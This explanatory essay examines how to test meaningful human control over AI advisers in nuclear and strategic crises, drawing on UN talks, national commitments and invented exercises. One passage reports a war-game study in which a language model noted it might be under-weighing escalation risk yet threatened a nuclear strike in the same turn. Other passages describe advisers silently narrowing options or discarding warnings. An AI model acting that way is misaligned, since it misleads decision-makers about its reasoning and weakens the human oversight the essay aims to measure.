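# Testing for meaningful human control when AI advises on strategic decisions

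## Where the criteria for meaningful human control come from

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people direct a machine involved in the use of force or merely approve what it does. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without anyone approving the individual strike. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, and diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have since proposed conditions for meeting the standard. Four conditions recur: the people in charge understand the system, have time to think, can intervene, and are accountable for the result.

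AI can also shape a decision about force by advising the person who makes it. An AI adviser gives a person assessments, options or recommendations but does not itself act. In a crisis, national leaders deciding under threat and time pressure whether to use force or put nuclear forces on alert could receive such advice after software has already sorted the warnings and ranked the options. A person would still formally decide. Writers on weapons developed most of the criteria for telling real control from merely formal control, so the history starts with them.

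### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. The British government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that such a promise means little until someone specifies what the human does. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen lights up is "in the loop", in the sense that nothing happens until he authorises it, but he may add nothing to the decision. The word "meaningful" distinguishes his control from that of a soldier who exercises judgement over each attack.

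Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes set out conditions for meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They started from two premises that they expected most states to accept: a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who fires on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is going on, is not exercising control. From these they derived their conditions: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene in time; and accountability to some standard.

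Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, had published a simpler account in 2015. Their primer requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also calls for proper design, testing and training to make their control effective. Horowitz and Scharre were wary of holding new weapons to a higher standard than existing ones. On their account, a soldier who launches a homing missile can have meaningful control even if he cannot call it back, because he controls the decision to launch. Roff and Moyes put more weight on the chance to intervene afterwards. This dispute matters much less for an AI adviser, which finishes its work before anyone decides to act.

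Neither account explains why control should matter for responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered an explanation in 2018, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two conditions to systems that combine people and machines, and called the results tracking and tracing.

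Tracking requires the whole system, including people and procedures, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks to stop an advance, and the weapon keeps striking tanks whose crews have surrendered. The weapon is still hitting targets that fit its description, but it no longer tracks the commander's reasons. Tracing requires that, for any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible. This requirement becomes awkward when that person is a head of government. On this theory, having a person at the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A weapon can be under such control without one, provided that it follows people's reasons and somebody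 competent answers for it.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, asked in 2020 what the human is there to do. They distinguished three roles:

- As a fail-safe, the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians.
- As a bearer of accountability, the person gives the law someone to hold responsible when an attack breaks it.
- As a moral agent, the person ensures that a decision over human life comes from a being capable of moral judgement.

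Each role requires something different of the human. A fail-safe has to spot an error and stop it in time. Someone who is held accountable needs a fair chance to affect the outcome, or they become a scapegoat. A moral agent has to weigh the reasons for a decision, even if the result would be good anyway. If an accurate system recommends a justified strike and an official approves it without reading the recommendation, there was no error for a fail-safe to catch, but nobody acted as a moral agent by weighing the reasons for the strike.

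In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It asked them to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and to require human supervision and the means to intervene and switch the system off in time. In a working paper for the UN session that opened in August, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on systems that target people directly, and for limiting others to objects that are military by nature.

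### The four criteria, and who asks for them

The definitions overlap enough to yield a working standard with four parts. Understanding means the decision-makers know what the system can and cannot do, and what its output is based on, well enough to challenge it. Time to deliberate means they have enough time after receiving the output to weigh it against other information. Ability to intervene means they have both the authority and the practical means to reject, change or stop what the system proposes. Accountability means an identifiable person answers for the outcome and was able to affect it.

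Liu and Xu come close to this with their formula of "understandable, intervenable, and accountable" participation, and they cite a separate definition that includes informed choices within adequate timeframes. The diplomats' version appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), where states discuss these weapons at the UN in Geneva. For systems that only advise, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* gives the fullest statement. In it, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

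| Text | Understanding | Time to deliberate | Ability to intervene | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes (2016) | Accurate information on aim, technology and setting | Judgement must be "timely"; no more specific demand | Timely intervention | Yes, to some standard |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Informed, conscious decisions | No separate condition | Through design, testing and training | No separate condition |
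| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) | At least one person in the chain understands the system | No separate condition | Not necessarily at the moment of action | Tracing |
| Red Cross position (2021) | Ban on unpredictable systems | No separate condition | Supervision, intervention, deactivation | No separate recommendation |
| GGE on LAWS draft | Testing, training, understandable interfaces | None | Timely deactivation | States and individuals stay responsible |
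| ICRC on advice | Users can understand and challenge outputs | Sufficient time and space for deliberation | Capacity to disregard outputs | Stays with people |

Time to deliberate is the criterion with the least support in the debate over autonomous weapons. The texts in that debate mostly call for quick reactions, such as a prompt shutdown, because an autonomous weapon may act faster than its operator can think. The commander does the careful thinking before launch, when fixing the area, the duration and the kinds of target. When AI advises on a decision, people have to do that thinking between the machine's output and the deadline. The ICRC makes this point mainly about attacks on the battlefield, but it adds that compressed decision times also matter at the strategic level, where whether a conflict escalates may depend on how people respond to machine-generated analysis. Time to deliberate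 may therefore be the most important criterion in a crisis.

### Control or judgment

The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. "Appropriate" leaves room for very little human involvement where circumstances justify it, and American diplomats told the UN group in 2018 that no single level suits every situation. A commander who carefully decides to release a weapon has exercised judgment even if nobody can influence what the weapon does next, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence. Liu and Xu note that American officials have criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous.

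That criticism is fair when applied to the phrase alone, and it is one reason to break the standard into parts that someone can test. When the machine only advises, "judgment", the American term, is a more demanding standard than "control". A president who receives a recommendation always has control in the thin sense that nothing happens without an order, but it is much harder to establish whether the president exercised any judgment of their own.

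The UN group has moved towards the same vocabulary. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that the group replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States then argued over that phrase as well, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes. Hepworth and colleagues would go further and drop the idea of meaningful human control, because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their alternative borrows from mission command, the military practice in which a leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. That may suit an officer directing a group of robots, but it fits a strategic crisis decision badly, because the leaders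 still have to settle the purpose and the acceptable risk, and the AI adviser may already have shaped how they see both.

### The UN talks in late 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block an outcome. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

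According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in his summary that states had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures so that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect, and provisions about responsibility and accountability.

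According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes to widely supported provisions, and the final agreed text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and so has an interest in the complaint, but Austria's delegate also told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. These removals matter for testing control because explainability bears directly on understanding, and traceability on accountability.

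The language that remains in the report creates no new legal obligations. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. Russia agreed that human control is important and said each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as still mainly an academic construct, with no universally accepted definition and no place in humanitarian law.

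The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, left this unchanged and gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. About a hundred states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

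The UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, has moved faster. Its resolution of 1 December, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons as well as humanitarian law. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states either. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want a process outside the convention.

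### What an AI adviser is, and how it differs from a weapon

Military writers call AI advisers decision-support systems. The ICRC defines these as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The uses it lists include decisions about whom to attack or detain, military strategy, and attempts to predict what an adversary will do. Some outputs are descriptive, for instance that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. Others are prescriptive, for instance that the vehicle is probably an enemy tank, with 85% confidence, and that long-range artillery is the best response. Older systems follow rules written by programmers and always give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems infer rules from training data and work with probabilities. They can handle messier questions, but they also fail in ways that testing does not reveal,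 and users find it harder to see the assumptions behind an answer.

An autonomous weapon is legally distinct from an AI system that advises on decisions. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the description that states agreed in September, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. Artificial intelligence is not part of the definition. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and that the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about force.

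The two cases also differ in what people may not know. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A leader who follows an AI adviser knows what order they are giving, but may not know why it came to seem right.

Sari points out that earlier drafts of the definition required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station feeding data to a missile battery. The final wording requires only that components operate together, and it depends on what the combination can do. Read literally, it could cover an analytical engine whose output feeds a targeting network. It still excludes an AI adviser that briefs a cabinet and has no technical link to any weapon, so the UN talks do not address strategic advisers.

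AI advisers are already in military use. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir for its operational command, partly to speed up decisions. The software combines intelligence and supports targeting and planning. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian in November 2026, reports that Israel and the United States carried out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran with AI-based targeting systems, but does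 not name the systems. These cases are evidence that people approve machine advice on targets and operations at scale, but they are little evidence of how a head of government would treat advice on a nuclear alert.

Hepworth and colleagues observe that a system that only shows commanders a picture of the situation still influences their decisions, but so does every other piece of information they assess. This raises an objection to applying a standard of control to AI advice, because if influence alone meant a loss of control, any leader who read an intelligence briefing would have lost control too.

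Holland Michel's report for the Red Cross suggests that an ordinary briefing differs from a complex system's advice because it passes through many hands, and at each step somebody can doubt the data or question the inference. A complex system can merge those steps into a single output, so the person at the end only approves or rejects a finished plan. They then have to judge only whether to rely on the system, which becomes harder with every step the system absorbs.

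## Which parts of an AI-advised decision the criteria should cover

An assessor testing the four criteria must first settle how much of the decision to cover. Before a leader gives an order about nuclear forces, sensors deliver data, somebody raises a warning, analysts assess what is happening, staff draw up options, and an adviser recommends one. An AI adviser can do any or all of these five steps.

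In a hypothetical dispute between two nuclear-armed neighbours, one side's satellites and radars detect what may be missile launches. An AI adviser combines the sensor data into a single picture. It then recommends either alerting the nuclear forces, which means sending crews to their posts and readying weapons for use, or holding, which means leaving the forces as they are while more data come in. The head of government decides. An assessor who looks only at the moment of decision would find that she was plainly in control, but her control is less clear if the assessor also asks how her options were narrowed to those two.

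### The order alone, or the advice as well

One answer is that only the order needs human control, and that a person already gives it. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. In every known arrangement, a national leader decides, and a human chain of command passes on the order and is supposed to prevent any launch the leader has not ordered. A rule covering only the order is also easy to state, and investigators can check afterwards whether a leader gave it.

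A rule covering everything that informed the order would have no obvious limit. It would apply even to Cold War early-warning systems, which already had some automation, as Saltini (2025) notes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*.

An example from Lin shows the weak point of this position. He imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human is still in the loop, but Lin finds this "hardly reassuring", because the leader can refuse the recommendation but has only what the system provides to base a refusal on. The Cold War systems, by contrast, passed information to people in the chain of command, who had to judge for themselves whether an attack was under way.

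Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give the fullest argument for the wider scope. Starting from the human's role as a fail-safe, they argue that an AI adviser needs an extra fail-safe even if a person always takes the final decision. Time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors often leave that person unable to check the advice or dissent from it, so that only "a procedural façade of control" remains. They also doubt that fast processing gives leaders more time, since checking the output may use up the time saved.

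They base their requirement on the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, but apply it to AI advice instead of weapons. Decision-makers must be able "to assess the veracity" of what the system infers from its sensors, form considered judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter the system's information and advice.

In the invented crisis, assessing would mean that the leader's staff can check whether the tracks on the screen are missiles, for instance by asking a radar crew what they see. Judging would mean weighing the recommendation against facts the adviser lacks, such as a private message from the other government that morning, and predicting how that government will react to the alert. Filtering would mean that the staff can exclude data from one satellite with a record of false alarms and see whether the recommendation changes.

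Amoroso and colleagues draw much of their evidence from press reports about targeting in Gaza, where officers felt that their superiors judged them by output. A head of government has no superior judging her by output, and she may face a missile warning only once in her career. Amoroso and colleagues confine their claim to operational decisions, although one of their two scenarios is nuclear early warning. Lin's example better supports extending the standard to heads of government because it does not depend on haste or hierarchy. Even a calm leader with an hour to decide cannot check advice if all her information comes from the adviser. The extended requirement still needs a limit, since it covers every inference the system makes.

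### Objections to the term itself

Russia accepts human control but opposes writing the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It told the UN in December 2024 that international law does not clearly define the term, and it objected to "predictability" and "explainability" for the same reason, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the US-based Arms Control Association reviewed in July 2026.

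This objection is strong for treaties, which are of little use unless the parties can tell a breach from compliance. If two states promised meaningful control and ran identical systems, each could accuse the other of breaking the promise. A scrupulous government would also hold itself to strict limits while a careless one called its rubber stamp meaningful. But an assessor of one government's system needs only testable requirements, such as that officials name the sensors behind a warning. Russia's own formula is no more exact than "meaningful control". In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, it said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, without defining "decisive".

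The best argument for applying the "meaningful human command" of Hepworth and colleagues to advice is that no head of government can supervise the fusion of thousands of radar returns, and a rule requiring her to do so will add paperwork without giving her control. She can, however, give instructions before a crisis. For example, she might require that the AI never recommend an alert based on a single sensor, or that it always offer waiting as an option.

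In the paper's fictional illustration, a commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and the vehicle offers three routes: a fast and exposed one, a partly hidden one, and a slow one with good cover. The commander tries different settings, picks the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to ask before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour, the radio link fails, and the vehicle goes ahead without approval. The commander approves the detour partway through. This arrangement is sensible for medical transport, but later approval is worth little in a missile crisis, because nobody can take back an alert that the other side has already seen. Hepworth and colleagues say that their concept covers all military AI, but an example about a vehicle with a fixed destination is weak support for that claim. An assessor should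 examine the leader's standing instructions as well as what happens in the crisis itself.

Lin recommends weighing risks use by use. He does not propose this as a substitute for meaningful human control, a phrase he endorses because it directs attention to what the human is supposed to do. He adds six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in the nuclear field less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
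- commercial firms are pursuing something similar;
- people have enough time to review the output;
- somebody can check the output against a clear ground truth;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- safeguards exist against the worst results of a failure.

He holds that a use makes more sense the more of these it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

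The invented adviser does badly on this list. The stakes are about as high as they can be, the staff have only minutes to review its advice, and no company sells advice on nuclear alerts. Analysts can later check the adviser's output on whether missiles were in the air, but they may never agree on whether alerting was wise. Lin thinks AI is better suited to optimisation than to recommending courses of action. The adviser can meet the separability condition if officials can handle the crisis without it. The safeguard is the leader's ability to refuse the advice, which is what the test is meant to check.

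This sorting is useful before anyone builds a system, and it suggests treating sensor fusion and recommendation as separate uses. Lin also notes that the risk depends on a country's forces. A false warning is more dangerous for a state with missiles in silos, because it might launch them on warning before they are destroyed. His conditions can be used to rate a type of use, but they cannot establish whether a particular leader controlled a particular decision. The four criteria are meant to test that.

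### What the nuclear powers have promised

Governments have already taken positions on scope, usually without presenting them that way. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for an earlier NPT review conference, has the most detailed wording. Later texts change that wording, and small differences would allow an AI adviser very different roles. The quotations below are as the Arms Control Association gives them, and the last column gives a literal reading of each text.

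| Commitment | What it places under human control | What it would let an AI adviser do without people |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Any step the government does not class as critical |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything up to and including the recommendation |
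| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Human action "in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Everything before the President decides |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions | Much or little, depending on whether one person anywhere in the informing is enough |

The 2022 paper has the widest scope because it covers informing a decision as well as executing it. How much it covers in practice depends on which actions count as "critical". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that states have not fully spelled this out. In the invented crisis, one government could class the raising of a warning as critical and station officers there to confirm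 every alarm. Another could class only the leader's briefing as critical and automate everything before it, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

The American wording of 2026 resembles that of the Pentagon's October 2022 nuclear review, which promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, but omits "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the newer text as a reaffirmation of the older policy, and the change may be simple shortening. Read strictly, though, the new wording could extend human involvement to all informing, whether critical or not. It could also require only that a person take part somewhere in the process, in which case it would be enough for an aide to read the AI adviser's recommendation aloud to the President.

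The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower than either. Lin's automated chain, from satellite to recommendation, would fully satisfy it. The statement still matters as a rare joint position of the two rivals, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* says it is unclear whether they have taken any steps in line with it. The American defence act protects the steps after the President has decided, so it does not limit how advice reaches him.

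All four texts cover only the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the head of government in the invented crisis is deciding whether to put forces on alert. A government could let a machine decide on alerts and still argue that it had kept to the wording, even though an alert may provoke the other side into alerting its own forces. Some other promises cover more decisions but are less definite about what control involves. In 2022 Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever its use of AI. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which on a natural reading includes alerts. China's white paper of November 2025 refers to keeping weapons systems under human control but does not address AI advice.

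Clearer wording is unlikely soon. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*), so the American and Russian formulas of that year are national statements. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle altogether. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments have argued in private that a promise of human control may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, seeking wider support, dropped the sentence on nuclear decisions from its 2023 declaration on military AI. An assessor can still use the phrase "informing and executing", but has to work out independently which actions are critical.

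### How advice can settle a matter before the leader sees it

Deciding what the criteria should cover means going through the decision chain one step at a time. The details differ by country, and governments keep most of them secret, but Su and colleagues cite experts who found that all nuclear-armed states share some features, including high-level deliberation, information from both people and computers, and operations planned in advance.

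At the start of the chain, the AI adviser can only use the data it receives. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a live American command computer, which then displayed an attack. Lin argues that an AI system integrating the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains exactly what the sensors would report in a real attack. Only somebody who looked beyond the sensor data could have discovered the mistake. If the adviser's designers decide which sources it uses, they also decide which errors people later in the chain cannot catch.

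The next step is to decide whether a signal deserves a warning. Saltini expects states to want AI to help vet possible launches before military and political leaders hear of them, because the volume of sensor data keeps growing. The system may raise a false alarm, which at least reaches somebody who can question it, or it may dismiss a real launch, in which case the leader has no advice to reject and does not know that there was anything to decide.

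People who assess a system's output before it reaches leaders can make a great difference. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system falsely reported American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If the system had reported directly to the Soviet leaders, they would have had only its warning to go on and a few minutes to decide.

Assessment turns a warning into a judgement about the number, type and targets of the missiles. Saltini lists distinguishing between types of attack as a possible use of AI. This classification can strongly influence a decision if a government's policy depends on it. Su and colleagues point to Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, which refers to the receipt of data on missile launches, to how critical a threat from conventional weapons is, and to the effects of an attack on vital state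 or military sites. A system that supplied those findings would determine whether the doctrine's conditions applied. The leader would still have the legal authority to decide, but a finding that the threat was "critical" would already have largely determined the decision.

An AI adviser can do most to settle a decision unnoticed when it chooses which options to present. In the invented crisis, the adviser shows the head of government two courses, to alert or to hold. Suppose it recommends alerting and she decides to hold. She has rejected the recommendation but still chosen from the adviser's list. She might have preferred to telephone the other capital, or to wait three minutes for a second radar to confirm the tracks, but neither option was on the screen. If a test counts only rejected recommendations, her refusal would look like good evidence of control, even though the adviser had limited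 her options.

Amoroso and colleagues offer a psychological reason to expect the effect. They cite what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of judging on the information at hand as though nothing else existed. A list on a screen is easy to see, but alternatives take effort to imagine, especially in a hurry. They use the example of a list of bombing targets. The effect may be weaker in a cabinet, which has more people who might think of a missing option and more authority to ask for one.

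Leaders have never drawn up all their own options. In the United States, as Su and colleagues describe, military commands nominate and vet the targets for nuclear weapons, and the defence secretary must approve the plans. In India, an executive council supplies information to the political council, the only body that can authorise nuclear use. By the time an American president sees the options in a crisis, officials have argued over them for months. An AI adviser that composes options during the crisis skips that review. If it only selects from options that people approved earlier, the review keeps some of its value, but someone still has to find out which options the AI omits and why.

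When the adviser then recommends one option, it gives the leader a starting point, and Amoroso and colleagues expect judgements to stay close to such an anchor. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it, also pushes her towards the recommended option. She can ask for the reasons behind a recommendation, but she can't ask about options and warnings she was never shown. A test should therefore also cover the steps before the recommendation, when the adviser can leave out options and discard warnings.

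The chain also gives the extended requirement the limit it lacks. A step belongs in the test if the adviser's output there could change the order and nobody later in the chain could notice a mistake. In the invented crisis, sensor fusion, launch vetting and the choice of options all qualify. Software that predicts when missile parts will wear out does not, and neither does autocomplete in a staff paper, which Lin gives as an example of AI that nobody minds. An intelligence briefing with named authors usually doesn't qualify either, because the leader can question them.

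The head of government does not have to do all the checking. A duty officer can control the warning step and planners can control the list of options, provided that each meets the criteria at their own step and can get an objection to the head of government in time. The assessor then has to test them as well as the head of government.

### Sixty invented exercises

To see whether people control these steps, the government in the invented case holds 60 crisis exercises in a year. Officials play the head of government and her staff. Each exercise opens with a possible missile launch and ends with an order to alert, to hold, or to do something else the players think of. The organisers draw the scenarios from one mix that includes real attacks and false alarms, and randomly assign 40 exercises to run with the AI adviser and 20 without it. In those 20, human analysts work from the same kinds of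 sensor data under the same deadlines.

Drawing lots prevents the organisers from giving the adviser the easy crises or the hard ones, deliberately or not. More of the exercises include the adviser because only those can show whether people understand its output and when they reject it. The other 20 show what the same officials do when no machine has sorted the warnings or drawn up the list.

The organisers record which data the adviser used, which signals it dismissed, which options it generated, which of those it displayed, what it recommended, and what the leader ordered. In the exercises without the adviser, they record the same things about the human staff. If the staff often propose a call to the other capital in those 20 exercises and the proposal rarely comes up in the other 40, the assessor has a reason to look at how the adviser builds its list of options. A log that began with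 the recommendation would not show this difference.

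## Testing whether decision-makers understand the advice

The log of the sixty invented exercises records what the AI adviser recommended and what the leader ordered, but not whether she understood the reasons for the recommendation. The entries could be identical even if she had only skimmed the screen. To test understanding, the assessor has to decide what each person ought to know and then question them.

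### What the leader and her staff need to know

The head of government needs to know what the recommendation is based on, how uncertain it is and what it leaves out. Suppose the adviser recommends alerting the nuclear forces. The recommendation might be based on two radars showing tracks heading towards a missile base. It might leave out the fact that a satellite was out of position, and the option of telephoning the other capital.

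A single percentage can hide the difference between uncertainty about the threat and uncertainty about the advice. The AI may put the chance that the tracks are missiles at 70%. Its recommendation may also be unstable, so that it would change to "hold" if the staff ran the system again on the same data. A leader who knows only the 70% may think the advice is more consistent than it is.

An AI adviser may state its doubts without acting on them. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but in the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. A leader who read that caveat in a briefing might reasonably assume that the recommendation already took it into account.

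The staff need to know which false alarms the adviser tends to mistake for real attacks, which attacks it tends to miss, and what makes its recommendations harsher. They can learn this before a crisis, but the leader may first encounter the system during one.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, combines several of these demands in the term "meaningful human deliberation". He means a person's capacity to assess and compare AI-generated courses of action under uncertainty, with enough time and awareness of the system's limits to judge the advice instead of passively accepting it. He treats this capacity as a precondition of meaningful human control, and he thinks it is a better standard for AI advisers than knowledge of how the system functions, which is a common demand in the weapons debate.

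Understanding a recommendation differs from understanding the model that produced it. An engineer who knows how the software was trained may have no idea whether tonight's radar tracks justify an alert, while a leader who follows the argument for the alert may not know that this model recommends alerts whenever a deadline is near. Neither kind of knowledge replaces the other, but different people can hold them, provided that whoever knows the model's tendencies can warn whoever is reading the recommendation.

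### Restating, predicting and reversing the advice

The simplest test is to ask the head of government, after an exercise and without access to the screen, why the adviser recommended what it did, how certain its advice was and what it left out. The assessor checks her account against the log. If she says that a satellite confirmed the launch and the log shows only radar tracks, she misunderstood. This test catches gross failures with little effort, but someone with a good memory can pass by repeating the adviser's explanation without being able to question it.

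Asking decision-makers to restate the model's reasons has a deeper weakness, because those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Payne tried to reduce this problem by having his models write an assessment and a forecast before they chose an action. He found some signs that the writing affected the choice. For instance, Claude stopped escalating at the limit it had stated. But in games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its own worsening position and then chose restraint. A leader who accurately restated that model's reasoning would have expected the wrong action.

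Asking people to predict what the adviser will recommend in a new case avoids relying on the adviser's stated reasons. In the invented example, the organisers write 20 new crises after the exercises end, so that the predictions cannot affect anyone's orders. The staff read each crisis and write down whether they expect the adviser to recommend alerting or holding, and the organisers then run the adviser. The staff predict 13 of the 20 recommendations correctly.

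The staff's score of 13 out of 20 does not show understanding, because someone guessing between two options would do at least as well about 13% of the time. Twenty guesses can turn out right or wrong in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and 137,980 of these contain 13 or more right answers. The staff would have needed 15 to meet the usual standard, which requires that chance produce a score at least that high less than 5% of the time.

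The result does not show ignorance either. Staff who could predict four recommendations in five would still score 13 or lower about 9% of the time. Twenty cases are too few for a precise test. If the staff had correctly predicted 65 out of 100 recommendations, the same success rate, someone guessing would have done at least as well less than once in 500 attempts.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline if the adviser favours one answer. Suppose it recommended holding in 14 of the 20 cases. Someone who wrote "hold" every time, without reading anything, would have got 14 right, more than the staff did. The assessor should therefore compare the staff's score with this strategy as well as with random guessing.

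Decision-makers may also score poorly because the AI's advice is inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on nuclear policy, asking each question five times and shuffling the order of the answers. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Google's Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

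If a system gives different answers to the same case, that limits how well anyone can predict it. If the invented adviser gave its usual answer four times in five, a person who knew the usual answer in every case could expect to score only about 16 out of 20. The organisers should run each case several times to find this limit before they blame the staff for low scores. If the limit is low, the leader's staff cannot understand the adviser well enough to predict its advice, however hard they study.

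An officer can predict the adviser's recommendations without knowing whether they are good. For example, an officer who has noticed that the adviser recommends alerting whenever there are more than two tracks may predict it perfectly. To test whether the staff know when the adviser errs, the organisers can ask them to mark the cases it will get wrong. The organisers can check the answers because they wrote the crises and know which are false alarms.

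The remaining test asks the leader to name evidence that would reverse the advice. She might answer that the adviser would switch to "hold" if the second radar detected nothing. To check her answer, the organisers change that one fact and run the adviser again. This test comes closest to measuring what she would need in a crisis, because if she knows what would reverse the advice, she knows what to ask or whom to call before she gives an order.

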